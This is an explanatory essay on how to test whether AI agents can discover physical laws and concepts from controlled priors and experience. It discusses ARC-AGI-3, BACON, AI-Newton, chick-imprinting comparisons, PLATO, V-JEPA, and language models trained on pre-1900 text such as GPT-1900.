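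A pre-trained agent may also lack some of the permitted priors. Luo and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, came close to human performance at understanding people's intentions but failed badly at working out how a scene looks from someone else's position, which children can reportedly do by the age of three. Current models may well do better, but the result is a good reason to test for the permitted priors separately. Otherwise, an agent that fails a physics task because it can't follow the objects could seem bad at physical reasoning.

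Latapie would make the list of permitted priors binding on ARC solvers. A particular objection is to systems that train on the benchmark's 400 public training puzzles, because they no longer approach the test puzzles with few preconceptions. But *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the training puzzles are meant to expose test-takers to all the core knowledge they need. A system that starts with random weights might have no other way to acquire the permitted priors.

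Latapie's concern is still legitimate, since a system could pick up tricks specific to ARC from the same puzzles. A designer could address this by teaching the permitted concepts through a different kind of task. His rule seems much harder to apply to a language model that has already been trained, because the model can't unlearn everything that isn't on the list.

People don't keep to the list either. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, asked 64 people to think aloud while they played ARC-AGI-3 games, and collected 144 successful runs. In 37 of them (about 26%), the player compared the game to something outside it. The true figure is probably higher, because players don't say everything they think. One player took an object for a teleport pipe from the Mario games, then dropped the idea when the object didn't behave that way. Language models made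 such comparisons in 26 of 119 successful runs, likening one game to peg solitaire and another to the electronic puzzle Lights Out.

Some of this borrowed knowledge was correct. Liu and colleagues compared when a player first recognised a rule with when the rule first took effect. In 57 of 1,425 cases (4%), recognition came first, so the player can't have learned the rule by seeing it operate. For five combinations of model and harness, the figure was between 7% and 11%. The games' designers had avoided written symbols, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go", and had tried to make the games unlike existing ones, so these figures give some idea of how much prior knowledge players can still use in carefully designed games.

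### What BACON and AI-Newton started with

Two programs that rediscovered known laws show how much the starting materials can matter. One of them, BACON, dates from the 1970s and 1980s, and Herbert Simon was the driving force behind it. It found several laws, including Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun to the time it takes to orbit.

BACON worked with a few simple rules. If two quantities rise together, it looks at their ratio. If one rises while the other falls, it looks at their product. If a quantity stays constant, it reports a law. With the distance D in multiples of the Earth's distance and the period P in years, the rules lead to the answer in three steps:

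| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.52 | 1.88 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

D and P rise together, so the program takes their ratio, D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D and gets D²/P. That term rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies those two and gets D³/P², which is constant.

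BACON's rules are general and contain no astronomy, but the columns of data it was given incorporate a good deal of astronomical knowledge. The OECD's *A framework for evaluating the AI-driven automation of science* notes that the claim of rediscovery was controversial because BACON fitted equations to data that were in effect cleaned up, which was very different from what Kepler had to do. Kepler started from the positions of planets as seen from a moving Earth. According to Quanta Magazine's *Machine Scientists Distill the Laws of Physics From Raw Data* (2022), it took him four years just to establish that the orbit of Mars is an ellipse. Before BACON began, someone had turned such observations into distances from the Sun and left out everything irrelevant.

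Clean data also made the last step easier. A 5% error in one planet's distance changes D³/P² by about 16%, and a program looking for a constant might then miss the right formula. BACON showed that a few rules of thumb can find a law once someone has chosen and measured the right quantities, but it didn't show that the same rules could have chosen those quantities.

AI-Newton, a program from Peking University, starts with less knowledge. Fang, Jian and colleagues (2025) write in *AI-Newton* that it derives physical laws from raw data without supervision or prior physical knowledge. They gave it 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and inclined planes, and added random errors to the measurements. They did not give it the concepts of mass, energy or force. In up to 1,200 rounds of analysis, it found an average of about 90 concepts and 50 general laws, including Newton's second law, the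 conservation of energy and the law of gravitation.

The program builds its concepts in stages. It can define velocity as the rate of change of position. It defines mass by how far a fixed spring stretches when a ball hangs from it. In some runs it instead used how fast a ball on a spring oscillates, and it can recognise that the two definitions give the same number. It first found that kinetic energy stays constant when balls collide elastically. This failed in experiments with springs, so it searched for a simple extra term that would keep the total constant, and found the energy stored in the spring.

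However, Fang and colleagues supplied the language used to express all this in AI-Newton. Each experiment comes with its objects sorted into types, their geometry, and coordinates for space and time. The program can use algebra and differentiation, so it can get velocity by differentiating position once. Its language has one category for properties that depend only on the object, such as mass, and another for universal constants. When it finds a conserved quantity, a built-in procedure proposes that quantity as a new concept. The program also chooses only among experiments that people designed. Han (2025), in *PKU Research Team Makes AI System that Autonomously Detects Scientific Laws*, says more modestly that AI-Newton's programming "encourages it to deduce concepts".

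AI-Newton started with no knowledge of mass or energy, but its design included the assumptions that objects have fixed properties and that constant quantities are worth naming. Its result is still much stronger than BACON's. Fang and colleagues report that the result doesn't depend on particular experiments, since the program still found the important laws when they removed some at random. AI-Newton can fairly be described as having found Newtonian mechanics when given objects, space, time, calculus and a physicist's idea of what a law looks like.

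### Setting the experience budget

An agent with a suitable prior can still fail because it saw too little. Suppose it observes that a pendulum 25 centimetres long has a period of one second and a pendulum one metre long has a period of two seconds. These measurements fit the true relation, period = 2√L, where L is the length in metres, but they also fit a straight line, period = 2/3 + 4L/3. A third measurement at half a metre might not distinguish the two formulas, because they give 1.41 and 1.33 seconds, a hard difference to catch with a hand-held stopwatch. At four metres they give 4 and 6 seconds, so a measurement there could rule one out.

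No finite set of measurements rules out every rival formula. Adding any nonzero multiple of (L − 0.25)(L − 1)(L − 4) to the true formula produces another that matches it at all three measured lengths and differs everywhere else. Philosophers call this underdetermination. People reject such formulas as needlessly complicated, which is a prior in favour of simplicity. If the answer key relies on that prior, the declaration should include it, because an agent that chose one of the more complicated formulas has not misread its data.

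Before blaming an agent for failure, the designer needs to know that the task was solvable. One way is to calculate what an ideal learner would conclude. The designer lists the candidate laws, gives each its declared prior probability, and applies Bayes' rule to the results of the most informative experiments within the budget. In the earlier example with 1,024 equally likely laws, the agent needed 15 measurements. After 10, the odds on the true law would be 1,024 to 1,023, a probability of about 50%, so an agent that failed half the time with a budget of 10 would be doing about as well as the ideal learner.

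This calculation needs a complete list of candidates, which most designers won't have for a rich world. They can test the task on people instead. The ARC Prize Foundation had 10 people attempt each ARC-AGI-3 game, and considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them independently completed every level. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that every game passed this check, not that everyone can solve them.

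A human check shows that a task is solvable with human priors, but an agent that has only the listed priors may still be unable to solve it. People may also fail at a solvable task, especially in a world whose laws go against everyday experience. It is therefore best to use both an ideal learner and a human group, at least on simplified versions of the task where the ideal learner's performance can feasibly be calculated.

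The designer should also check that the agent can't succeed by luck. For ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation aimed to reject any level that random actions would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts, though it tolerated easier opening levels. Random actions have a 1 in 355 chance of solving the first level of one game.

Human performance can also be a misleading basis for the budget. *ARC-AGI-3* stops an agent on a level after five times the number of actions that the median person needed. This saves money and suits a benchmark that compares agents with people, but the same rule could make a blank-slate test unfair. In the example with 1,024 laws, the agent whose prior favoured the true law needed only 2 measurements. Five times that is 10, which is too few for the agent with equal priors even if it reasons perfectly.

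### How much a few frames can show

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, made a case for very small observation budgets in "That Alien Message" (2008). The essay tells a story in which humanity receives a slow series of images from outside its universe and works out much of the senders' physics from them. Yudkowsky argues that people greatly underestimate how much an ideal reasoner could learn from little data. He says such a reasoner would be considering general relativity by the third webcam frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

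The argument has some force because images contain so much data. Three uncompressed 640-by-480 frames from an old webcam, at 24 bits per pixel, contain about 22 million bits, while picking out one law among 1,024 takes about 14. But those millions of bits don't necessarily help identify the law. If two laws predict the same pixels, the frames can't distinguish them, however many pixels there are.

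That is roughly the situation with the apple. At 30 frames a second, an apple released at the first frame has fallen about 2 centimetres by the third. At the Earth's surface, general relativity corrects Newton's theory by around one part in a billion, which over 2 centimetres is less than the width of an atom. Three positions can't even show that the acceleration is constant, because some constant acceleration fits any three points on a line. The pseudonymous writer titotal made a broader case against the claim in a 2023 reply, "Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?", and concluded that the frames don't contain enough information.

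Yudkowsky says only that the reasoner would be considering the theory, which makes his claim partly defensible. But an ideal reasoner that starts with every computable law as a hypothesis is already considering general relativity before the first frame arrives, so seeing the apple does little to explain why it considers the theory. A real agent also has limited computing power and may never consider a law that an ideal reasoner would consider at once.

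A designer can do the apple calculation for any test world. The designer works out what each of the most plausible rival laws predicts the agent's sensors will read, then compares the differences with the measurement error. If the laws predict the same readings in every experiment the agent can perform, more frames won't help, and the agent needs a better sensor or a wider choice of actions.

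## Training the agent only inside the test world

The strictest way to keep excluded knowledge out of an agent is to start it from random weights and train it only in the test world. Everything it knows then comes from its design or from experience the designer controlled.

### The procedure

1. Give the agent random weights. Train several copies that differ only in those weights, because a single copy may succeed or fail by luck.
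2. Fix everything the agent can sense in the test world, including any reward, and record what it receives.
3. Let it learn.
4. Freeze its weights, so that it can't learn the answers during the test.
5. Test it on cases where the concept and the surface regularities of the training world give different answers.

The last step is easy to get wrong. Suppose large blocks are harder to push than small ones, and every large block in the training world is blue while every small one is yellow. An agent that uses colour to predict the result of a push will do as well there as one that uses size. Testing the agent on a large yellow block would show which rule it has learned, whereas more training in the same world would not.

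An untrained copy of the agent should take the same test, because its score shows how much the architecture and the scoring method contribute without any experience. The designer can also retrain the agent without one part of its experience to find out whether that part mattered. Researchers who do this with animals call it controlled rearing.

### Chicks and their virtual copies

An agent can't reason about how objects move until it can tell an object from its background. Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024), in *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, tested whether artificial agents learn to do this when given the same experience as newly hatched chicks. An agent passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from a chick's. "Embodied" means the agent has to learn through a body it moves around.

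Chicks suit this purpose because they can walk and look after themselves from the first day, so experimenters can raise them without a hen and control everything they see. The Wood laboratory at Indiana University hatched 35 chicks in darkness and put each in its own chamber, with a screen at either end. For five days, the only object in the chamber was a virtual one that turned once every 15 seconds in front of a single background picture. Chicks imprint on a conspicuous moving object they see early in life, becoming attached to it and staying close.

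In the recognition trials that followed, one screen showed the familiar object and the other showed a new one. The score was the time a chick spent near the familiar object as a percentage of its time near either object, so chance was 50%. The object and its background had always appeared together during training, so a chick could have imprinted on either. The trials therefore mixed old and new backgrounds. The table gives the scores that two perfectly consistent strategies would produce.

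| Test pair | Follows the object | Follows the background |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar object on familiar background, new object on new background | 100% | 100% |
| Familiar object on new background, new object on familiar background | 100% | 0% |
| Both objects on the familiar background | 100% | 50% |
| Both objects on new backgrounds | 100% | 50% |

The chicks scored well above 50% on all four kinds of pair, and also when the objects appeared at angles 30 or 60 degrees away from the training view. In separate trials with a blank second screen, they spent 84% of their time near the familiar object, and every chick preferred it.

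Garimella and colleagues then copied the chambers in a video game engine and put agents with random weights inside. Each agent received 64-by-64-pixel images from a camera in its virtual head, and could walk, turn and look up or down. To imitate the chicks' attachment, the researchers rewarded the agent in proportion to how much of its view the object filled. It trained by reinforcement learning for 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. The researchers then froze its weights and ran 1,080 recognition trials.

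The study compared several designs, with 30 agents of each. The designs differed mainly in the encoder, the part of the network that condenses an image into a short list of numbers.

| Design | Agents that learned to approach the object |
|---|---|
| Small encoder (3 layers) | 30 of 30 |
| Medium encoder (10 layers) | 30 of 30 |
| Large encoder (18 layers) | 28 of 30 |
| Retina-like filter that passes on only changes in brightness | 26 of 30 |
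| Short-term memory | 30 of 30 |
| Small encoder, ten times as much training | 26 of 30 |

Nearly all the agents imprinted, but every design failed the recognition test. For instance, the agents with small encoders scored at chance when both objects were on the familiar background and when both were on new backgrounds, as an agent would if it followed the background.

Too little experience probably isn't the reason. The standard training used a million frames and the longer version used ten million. Pandey, Wood and Wood roughly estimate in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* that a newborn's visual system takes in 430,000 images on its first day. At that rate, it would take in about two million in five days.

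For comparison, Garimella and colleagues dropped the blank-slate condition and gave agents encoders pre-trained on large collections of images or video, including Meta's DINOv2 and Segment Anything. The agents still failed, even though parts of these encoders separated the object from the background, so poor visual perception doesn't fully explain the failures either. Garimella and colleagues suspect that the hard part is discovering which visual features to use.

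During training, an agent that walked towards the background also reached the object, so it earned the same reward as one that followed the object. The agents therefore did what they were rewarded for, and the test mainly showed that chicks and agents have different priors about what to follow. The images contained one clue to which part was the object, since it turned while the background stayed still. Infants use motion to pick out objects, and so do people recovering from blindness. The retina-like filter and the short-term memory were meant to let the agents use motion too, but neither was enough.

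The chicks may hatch with a rich prior. The same laboratory raised other chicks in a virtual world where no object passed behind another, and they still behaved as though a hidden object continued to exist. The newborn test therefore matches the experience of chicks and machines but not what they start with. An agent that performs much worse than a chick can still have learned a lot from a blank start.

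### Networks that matched the chicks

Machines appear to do much better in another of the laboratory's experiments. Chicks spent a week with an object that rocked back and forth through 60 degrees, and then had to recognise it in 11 ranges of views they had never seen. Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, raised 312 embodied agents in virtual copies of the chicks' chambers. A curiosity algorithm rewarded each agent for novel input, and the agents got no reward for approaching the object.

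All the chicks imprinted, compared with 37% of the agents. When shown the object from new views, 87% of the chicks recognised it, compared with 5% of the agents. The agents' 5% may be due to chance. Pak and colleagues counted a chick as successful if its preference passed a significance test at the 5% level. If they used the same one-sided threshold for the agents, about one in 20 would pass by chance. Another 21% of the agents preferred the unfamiliar object, which in most trials looked more like the training images, pixel by pixel, than the familiar object did. Some of them may also have recognised it as new and approached it because they had learned to seek novelty.

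Networks without bodies did far better on the same problem. In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2024), Pandey, Lee and colleagues moved a camera through the virtual chamber, recorded 10,000 images for each rearing condition, and trained convolutional networks on them from random weights. The five learning algorithms scored between 68.5% and 82.6%, where chance was again 50%. Vision transformers, which have less built-in spatial structure than convolutional networks, also matched the chicks after training on 80,000 images.

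These networks had an easier task than the embodied agents because they didn't have to choose where to go or what to look at. The researchers had already moved a camera through the chamber. To help the networks tell the objects apart, the researchers also attached a linear classifier, a simple formula that weighs a network's internal numbers and gives one of two answers. They trained the classifier on labelled images of both objects from 11 view ranges, then tested it on the twelfth. Each chick had seen only one object from one range, without labels.

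The labels are at most part of the explanation. When the researchers trained the classifier on a single view range, the scores fell but stayed well above chance. The vision transformers also beat chance when the researchers replaced the classifier with an unsupervised decoder, which uses no labels. Still, the classifier could use labels to learn which of the network's features distinguished the objects, while the embodied agents had to learn this on their own. Garimella and colleagues came close to testing this explanation. They trained encoders on images from the chamber, much as in the image-only studies, and installed them in embodied agents. The agents still failed, but this was on the background task, not this one.

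Both sets of results can therefore be right. The images contain enough information to recognise the object, and a network can learn to extract it, but an agent that learns from reward may not act on it. A report that a blank-slate system "learned to recognise objects" could mean that it extracted this information or that it acted on it, so the report should specify how the examiner obtained the answer.

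The untrained controls are just as important here, because someone who saw only the final scores would have credited experience with much that came from architecture. A 10-layer convolutional network with random weights scored 60.1% when the researchers attached the labelled classifier. A 34-layer one scored 76.1%, higher than the weakest trained network in the comparison. Training raised the 10-layer network to 88.9% with the best algorithm but improved the 34-layer network by only 4.2 points.

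In *Solving the origins of knowledge*, Wood describes his laboratory's models as "generic (blank slate)" networks with no innate knowledge. That description fits their weights, but it is less accurate for a convolutional network, whose design alone can bring it to 76%.

### Learning about shape from one object

Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), in *Computational origins of shape perception*, then tested whether a network could learn something more general from such a sparse world than how to recognise one object. They showed the network 16 new objects, made by combining four shapes with four colours, and measured how similar its internal representations of them were, without using a labelled classifier. Untrained vision transformers grouped the objects by colour. After training on 80,000 images from a chamber containing a single two-sided object, all but the smallest transformers grouped the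 new objects by shape instead.

The researchers then repeated the training with parts of the experience missing. When they shuffled the order of the images, the transformers no longer learned to group by shape. When they removed the camera's head movements, or made the camera jump between positions instead of travelling, most of the transformers became only partly sensitive to shape. Results also varied by chance between transformers trained under the same condition. When the camera jumped only from side to side, 4 of 10 additional transformers learned to group by shape, compared with 9 of 10 that had the full experience. A designer who had trained only one copy under each condition could easily have found no difference, or a difference in the opposite direction.

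Convolutional networks learned to group by shape in all these conditions except when the images were out of order. Their built-in spatial structure seems to have made up for the missing views. Researchers who fix an agent's experience in a test therefore also have to report its architecture.

The designers also contributed to the transformers' preference for shape by altering the training images. The program randomly blurred, cropped and flipped the images, turned some grey and shifted the colours of others, while the network learned to represent neighbouring frames as similar. When the researchers trained transformers on videos from cameras worn by adults, the networks didn't group by shape without these alterations, and only turning images grey and shifting their colours helped. Training a network to treat a red view and a green view as the same thing effectively teaches it to ignore colour.

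Pandey and colleagues suggest that an eye could have the same effect as the alterations. They replaced the alterations with a filter that keeps colour only in a small central patch, roughly as the human retina does, and all but the smallest transformers again learned to group by shape. Larger patches of colour didn't work. The filter is a more natural source for the prior, but the prior is still built in, now through the sensor. The explanation may not extend to chicks, because chickens have retinas dominated by colour-sensitive cones.

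### PLATO and the violation of expectation

Recognising an object is different from knowing how it will behave. Infants can't say what they expect an object to do, so developmental psychologists show them a possible event and an impossible one and measure how long they look at each. If they look longer at the impossible event, the psychologists infer that it violated an expectation. In one experiment, a ball rolls behind a pillar and comes out from behind a second pillar without crossing the gap between them. Infants of two and a half months look longer at this than at a ball that crosses the gap.

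In 2022 DeepMind used the method on PLATO, the model of intuitive physics whose pre-processing already outlined its objects. PLATO's networks learned from 300,000 short simulated videos of things rolling, falling, colliding and disappearing behind curtains. None of the videos showed the events in the test. PLATO predicted each next frame, and the researchers used its prediction error as a measure of surprise. Each test item was a set of two possible and two impossible videos, and PLATO passed if the impossible ones produced more total error.

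The impossible videos had to differ from the possible ones only in their physics. The researchers simulated two possible events that had one frame in common, for example because a screen hid the object at that moment. They then joined the beginning of each video to the end of the other at that frame. The possible and impossible videos in a set therefore contained exactly the same frames and pairs of neighbouring frames, so a network couldn't pass by detecting a strange picture or a sudden jump. It had to relate what came out from behind the screen to what had gone in.

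The researchers also built a version of PLATO that described each frame as a whole rather than object by object. It had the same capacity for representing a frame and about four million more adjustable weights for predicting the next one. The table shows how often each version's prediction error was higher for the impossible videos than for the possible ones. Chance is 50%.

| Concept | PLATO | Version without objects |
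|---|---|---|
| Continuity: objects don't jump from place to place | 89% | 71% |
| Directional inertia: objects don't change direction for no reason | 73% | 69% |
| Solidity: objects don't pass through each other | 72% | 50% |
| Object persistence: hidden objects don't vanish | 68% | 51% |
| Unchangeableness: objects keep properties such as shape | 66% | 49% |

PLATO was right more often than chance on every concept, although the differences in surprise were small. Its prediction error was higher on impossible videos than on possible ones by about 9% for continuity and about 1.4% for unchangeableness. An untrained version showed no effect, so PLATO learned its expectations from the videos. Training on 50,000 videos, which the researchers equate to 28 hours of viewing, was enough for an average accuracy of 75%. Without further training, PLATO also did better than chance on another group's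 videos, which showed unfamiliar objects such as rabbits and bowling pins.

However, PLATO is not a blank slate about objects. The simulator gave it the exact outline of every object in every frame and tracked each object between frames. This seems to help especially with persistence and unchangeableness, because keeping a separate record for each object is already close to assuming that objects endure. The untrained version's failure shows that the outlines and tracking weren't enough, and the failure of the version without objects suggests how much they helped. PLATO is good evidence that a network can learn how objects behave if it is given their outlines and tracking information.

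### Natural video

In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta reported similar results without supplying any objects. They tested V-JEPA, a model that learns from ordinary videos by predicting hidden parts of them. It predicts a learned internal description of those parts rather than their pixels. On IntPhys, a standard collection of possible and impossible videos, V-JEPA picked out the impossible video 98% of the time. Untrained networks with the same design and models that predict pixels scored close to chance. V-JEPA models trained on only one week of unique video still did better than chance.

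The untrained networks' poor scores are strong evidence that V-JEPA's expectations came from watching video. In the chick studies, networks with random weights scored up to 76% because a classifier trained on labelled answers could extract useful information from them. Garrido and colleagues compared prediction errors instead of training such a classifier, so an untrained network was much less likely to score well. They take their results as a challenge to the view that core knowledge has to be built in.

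V-JEPA has less built-in knowledge of objects than PLATO, but its training video is much harder to account for. People chose what to film, generally held the camera upright, and cut out the dull parts. Much of the footage shows people handling things. Training on natural video is therefore a form of pre-training, and it rules out the second step of the procedure, fixing and recording everything the agent senses, because nobody could list every physical regularity in such a collection.

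Natural video is a reasonable way to test whether a learner needs a built-in idea of objects to expect them to persist, since V-JEPA's network started with random weights and was trained without labels. But V-JEPA's score is little evidence that an agent can work out the rules of an unfamiliar world. The test videos obey the same rules as the training videos except where someone has deliberately broken them, and V-JEPA only receives video, so it never has to devise an experiment.

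### Inferring a property that no sensor shows

In 2019 Katja Ried and colleagues described a minimal learning agent that uses experiments to infer variables it cannot observe, such as an object's mass. Its world is much simpler than a chick's chamber. The agent receives the identities of an object and an experiment, predicts the result, and earns a reward if it is right. A layer of intermediate units connects the inputs to the predictions, and each correct prediction strengthens the links that led to it.

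A made-up case shows why this can work. Suppose there are three experiments with three possible results each:

- A spring stretches a little, a moderate amount or a lot when the object hangs from it.
- A standard push makes the object move off fast, at medium speed or slowly.
- A balance shows the object to be lighter than a reference weight, equal to it or heavier.

If the three results were unrelated, objects could show 27 different combinations. If all three depend on mass, and the objects come in only three masses, only three combinations occur. Once the agent has seen which results go together, the first result for a new object predicts the other two. An object would fit this pattern by luck one time in nine, and ten objects in a row would do so about once in 3.5 billion times. It is then very reasonable to conclude that a property the agent can't see determines all three results.

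An agent that memorised every result separately would have to do all three experiments on each new object, while an agent with an intermediate unit for "stretches the spring a lot, moves off slowly, outweighs the reference" would need only one. Testing on new objects therefore shows whether an agent has learned the hidden property or only a list of results. If the world also had experiments that depend on electric charge, their results would correlate with each other but not with the results for mass, so an agent could distinguish two hidden properties.

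The designers of such an agent still separate the objects, define the experiments, and divide the results into a few clear categories. They also provide a layer of intermediate units where the agent can represent a hidden property if it finds one. The agent forms its concept of that property from materials that people chose, as AI-Newton did when it defined mass by the stretch of a spring.

The agent's concept may also be less complete than the physicist's. In the made-up case, three unordered categories are enough for every prediction. An agent with only those categories couldn't predict how far the spring would stretch under two objects tied together, because it has no notion that masses add. A designer who wants to claim that an agent has discovered mass should include such a test.

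### Predicting orbits without finding the force

An agent can predict well without having found the cause of what it predicts. In 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch on simulated planetary orbits, and it learned to predict the planets' future positions accurately. The researchers wanted to know whether it had also learned Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

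It could have predicted the orbits with Newton's law. For short time steps,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

and the law gives the acceleration, which points towards the star and shrinks with the square of the distance. But a planet that circles a single star traces the same ellipse again and again. A network can fit an ellipse to the positions it has seen and continue along it at the right speed. Kepler described planetary motion in this way decades before Newton explained it. For a single planet the two methods give practically the same forecasts, so accuracy can't distinguish them.

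Vafa and colleagues therefore trained the network a little further on a new task, reporting the force on a planet, and then searched for the formula that best described its answers. The formula made no physical sense and changed when they used a different sample of solar systems. They concluded that the network had learned rules of thumb for the prediction task rather than the law behind the orbits.

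The new task may be part of the difficulty. Light and heavy planets at the same distance from a star accelerate almost equally, so their positions give very little information about their masses, and the force depends on mass. A designer repeating the experiment could ask for acceleration instead. But the difficulty of inferring mass wouldn't explain why the formula changed from one sample to another, and a network that relied on one law for all its predictions should have been able to apply it more consistently.

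The result is also a reason to be cautious about surprise scores. PLATO's and V-JEPA's scores showed that the models had expectations about objects, but an expectation can come from a rule of thumb as easily as from a physical law. An agent can expect a ball to come out from behind a screen without having learned what keeps the ball moving.

### What training from scratch costs

A blank-slate agent has to learn to see before it can learn any physics, so poor perception can make it fail a test before the test measures the intended concept. The simulated robots that learned to navigate from random weights had a similar problem in new buildings. Supplying the agent with objects, as DeepMind did for PLATO, avoids this problem but requires a larger prior.

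The agents and their worlds are also small. The encoders that Garimella and colleagues trained from scratch had between 0.6 million and 12 million weights, and the agents trained in a world with a single object. Size can affect what a model learns. In the shape experiments, the smallest transformer mostly failed to learn what the larger ones learned from the same images. A designer can build larger agents, but has to train many copies of each to distinguish a real effect from chance.

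For these reasons a failure is hard to interpret. Garimella and colleagues varied the encoder, the memory and the length of training, but all their agents used the same basic reinforcement algorithm and reward. They acknowledge that they tested a limited number of networks, and that a real chick has other needs, such as hunger and curiosity, that may shape what it learns. In the shape experiments, even turning some of the images grey could decide whether a transformer learned to group by shape. A failed test shows that one agent with one training recipe didn't learn the concept, but it doesn't show that agents of its kind can't.

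A designer can narrow down the cause of a failure by training the agent in an easier version of the world. In the chick test, for example, the object could appear on a hundred backgrounds instead of one. If the agent then recognises it on new backgrounds, the recipe works and the original experience was too sparse for that agent. If it still fails, the recipe is probably at fault, and the original result is very little evidence about what an agent could learn from the original experience.

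When an agent trained only in the test world succeeds, its success shows that a learner with that design can acquire the concept from that experience. It doesn't show that a large language model acquired the same concept in the same way, or could do so in a new world, because a language model has a different design and an enormous amount of other training. To find out what a language model can do without a particular piece of knowledge, researchers have to train one without it.

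## Limiting what a language model has read

Developers can create a specific gap in a capable language model's knowledge in three ways. They can train it only on texts from before a discovery, filter a topic out of its training data, or remove the knowledge after ordinary training, which researchers call unlearning.

| Method | Steps | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated corpus | Choose a cutoff date, collect earlier texts, strip out later additions, train from random weights, teach the model to answer questions | A full training run on a limited supply of badly scanned text | A misdated text contains the discovery |
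| Topic filtering | List what gives the topic away, delete matching text from a modern corpus, train from random weights | A full training run for each topic | The model reconstructs the topic from related text |
| Unlearning | Write questions about the target, adjust a finished model's weights until it stops answering them, check its other abilities | Much less computation, but new work for each target | The answers disappear but the knowledge stays in the weights |

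All three leave the model with most of what people have written, so none is as strict as training an agent only in the test world.

### Yin's seven tests

*"Turing Tests" For An AI Scientist* (Yin, 2024) proposes seven historical discoveries that an AI agent should be able to repeat without access to any human writing, and specifies what the agent would receive for each.

| Discovery | What the agent receives |
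|---|---|
| Kepler's three laws, and that the planets orbit the Sun | AstroPy, a software library that gives the position of any visible object in the sky at any time |
| The law of inertia, and acceleration under gravity | A library that controls the video game Minecraft |
| The equation for a vibrating string | A simulator that gives the position of each point on the string |
| Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism | A simulator of moving charges and their fields |
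| A way to calculate how a system develops from its starting state, at least as accurate as the fourth-order Runge-Kutta method | Software that calculates integrals |
| Huffman coding, which stores text compactly by giving common characters shorter codes | A large body of text and functions for handling bits |
| A sorting method whose expected running time grows as n log n for n items | Many examples of sorted lists, and the programming language Python |

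The agent must not have been trained on human knowledge, but it may use mathematical software and any data that contain no clues to the target. Yin argues that an important discovery spreads through the whole written record, directly and through the technologies that depend on it, so nobody could assemble a general training corpus without it. He leaves out chemistry, biology and geology because they need physical experiments or have too few observations.

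For the string and for Maxwell's equations, the agent also can't know calculus. The string equation is

∂²u/∂t² = c² × ∂²u/∂x²

where u is the string's displacement, t is time, x is the position along the string and c is the speed of the wave. In words, each point accelerates in proportion to how sharply the string curves there. An agent that already had second derivatives could calculate both sides and notice that they are proportional. Yin wants it to invent differentiation first.

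The tools he supplies make this rule hard to keep. SymPy, one of the permitted mathematics packages, has a command for differentiation, and AstroPy includes coordinate systems centred on the Sun. Minecraft poses a different problem because it doesn't follow Newton's laws. Most blocks stay in mid-air when nothing supports them, and moving objects slow down through built-in drag. An agent that measured carefully would therefore report laws that don't match the answer key.

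Yin's paper proposes the tests but doesn't report results. Several completed experiments resemble one of them, but none met his conditions. BACON found Kepler's third law from columns of data that people had prepared. AI-Newton found laws of motion, but its designers had supplied differentiation. Language models have recovered Huffman coding after unlearning it, but they had been trained on text about almost everything else in computer science.

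His rule also excludes every language model, since all of them learn from human text. Researchers who want to test one have to accept a weaker condition, and the simplest to state is a cutoff date for the training text.

### GPT-1900 and the Einstein test

Michael Hla trained a language model called GPT-1900, with 3.29 billion weights, on about 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text from before 1900. He then trained it further on physics texts and used reinforcement learning to make it reason about observations that contradict nineteenth-century physics. Hla's *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes one version, in which the model receives evidence about the photoelectric effect, blackbody radiation or radioactive decay and has to work out why the physics it knows can't account for it. This version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, and version 11 did best.

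This format gives the model a lot of help. Physicists in 1900 had plenty of puzzling results and had to find out which ones mattered, whereas GPT-1900 receives a selection made with hindsight. Explaining why an old theory fails is also easier than producing the new one. In the photoelectric effect, light knocks electrons out of a metal, and Einstein's theory of 1905 gives

highest energy of an electron = h × frequency of the light − energy needed to escape the metal

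where h is Planck's constant. An examiner could ask what happens when the light gets brighter at the same frequency. According to the formula, more electrons come out but the fastest are no faster. A model that predicted this, and a straight-line relation between energy and frequency, would have come much closer to Einstein's theory than one that suggested light might come in packets.

It can be reasonable to give the model observations in the prompt. Philipp Lenard reported only in 1902 that brighter light doesn't produce faster electrons, so a model with a cutoff of 1900 needs the prompt to include that fact. But the evaluator should count the choice of facts as part of what the agent was given.

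The cutoff is also imperfect. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* describes a separate version that Hla built because the standard base model, trained on 22 billion tokens, includes some data from after 1900. Version 6 appears to descend from the standard model.

Moving the cutoff date also changes how much a model has left to discover. *GPT-1905*, a companion model, was trained on about 40 billion tokens, including Planck's early work on energy quanta and Lorentz's theory of the electron. Planck had already related energy to frequency through the constant h, so GPT-1905 has less to infer to arrive at the photon than GPT-1900 does.

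In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a harder test, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. He suggested training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis would regard a system that succeeded as artificial general intelligence.

An examiner would need to ask for more than the general idea of curved space, because a model could be repeating the mathematician W. K. Clifford, who suggested in the 1870s that the motion of matter might really be a change in the curvature of space. A numerical prediction would be better evidence. In 1911 Einstein predicted that starlight passing the edge of the Sun would bend by 0.83 arcseconds. General relativity gives about 1.75, so a model that derived this larger value couldn't have copied it from a text of 1911.

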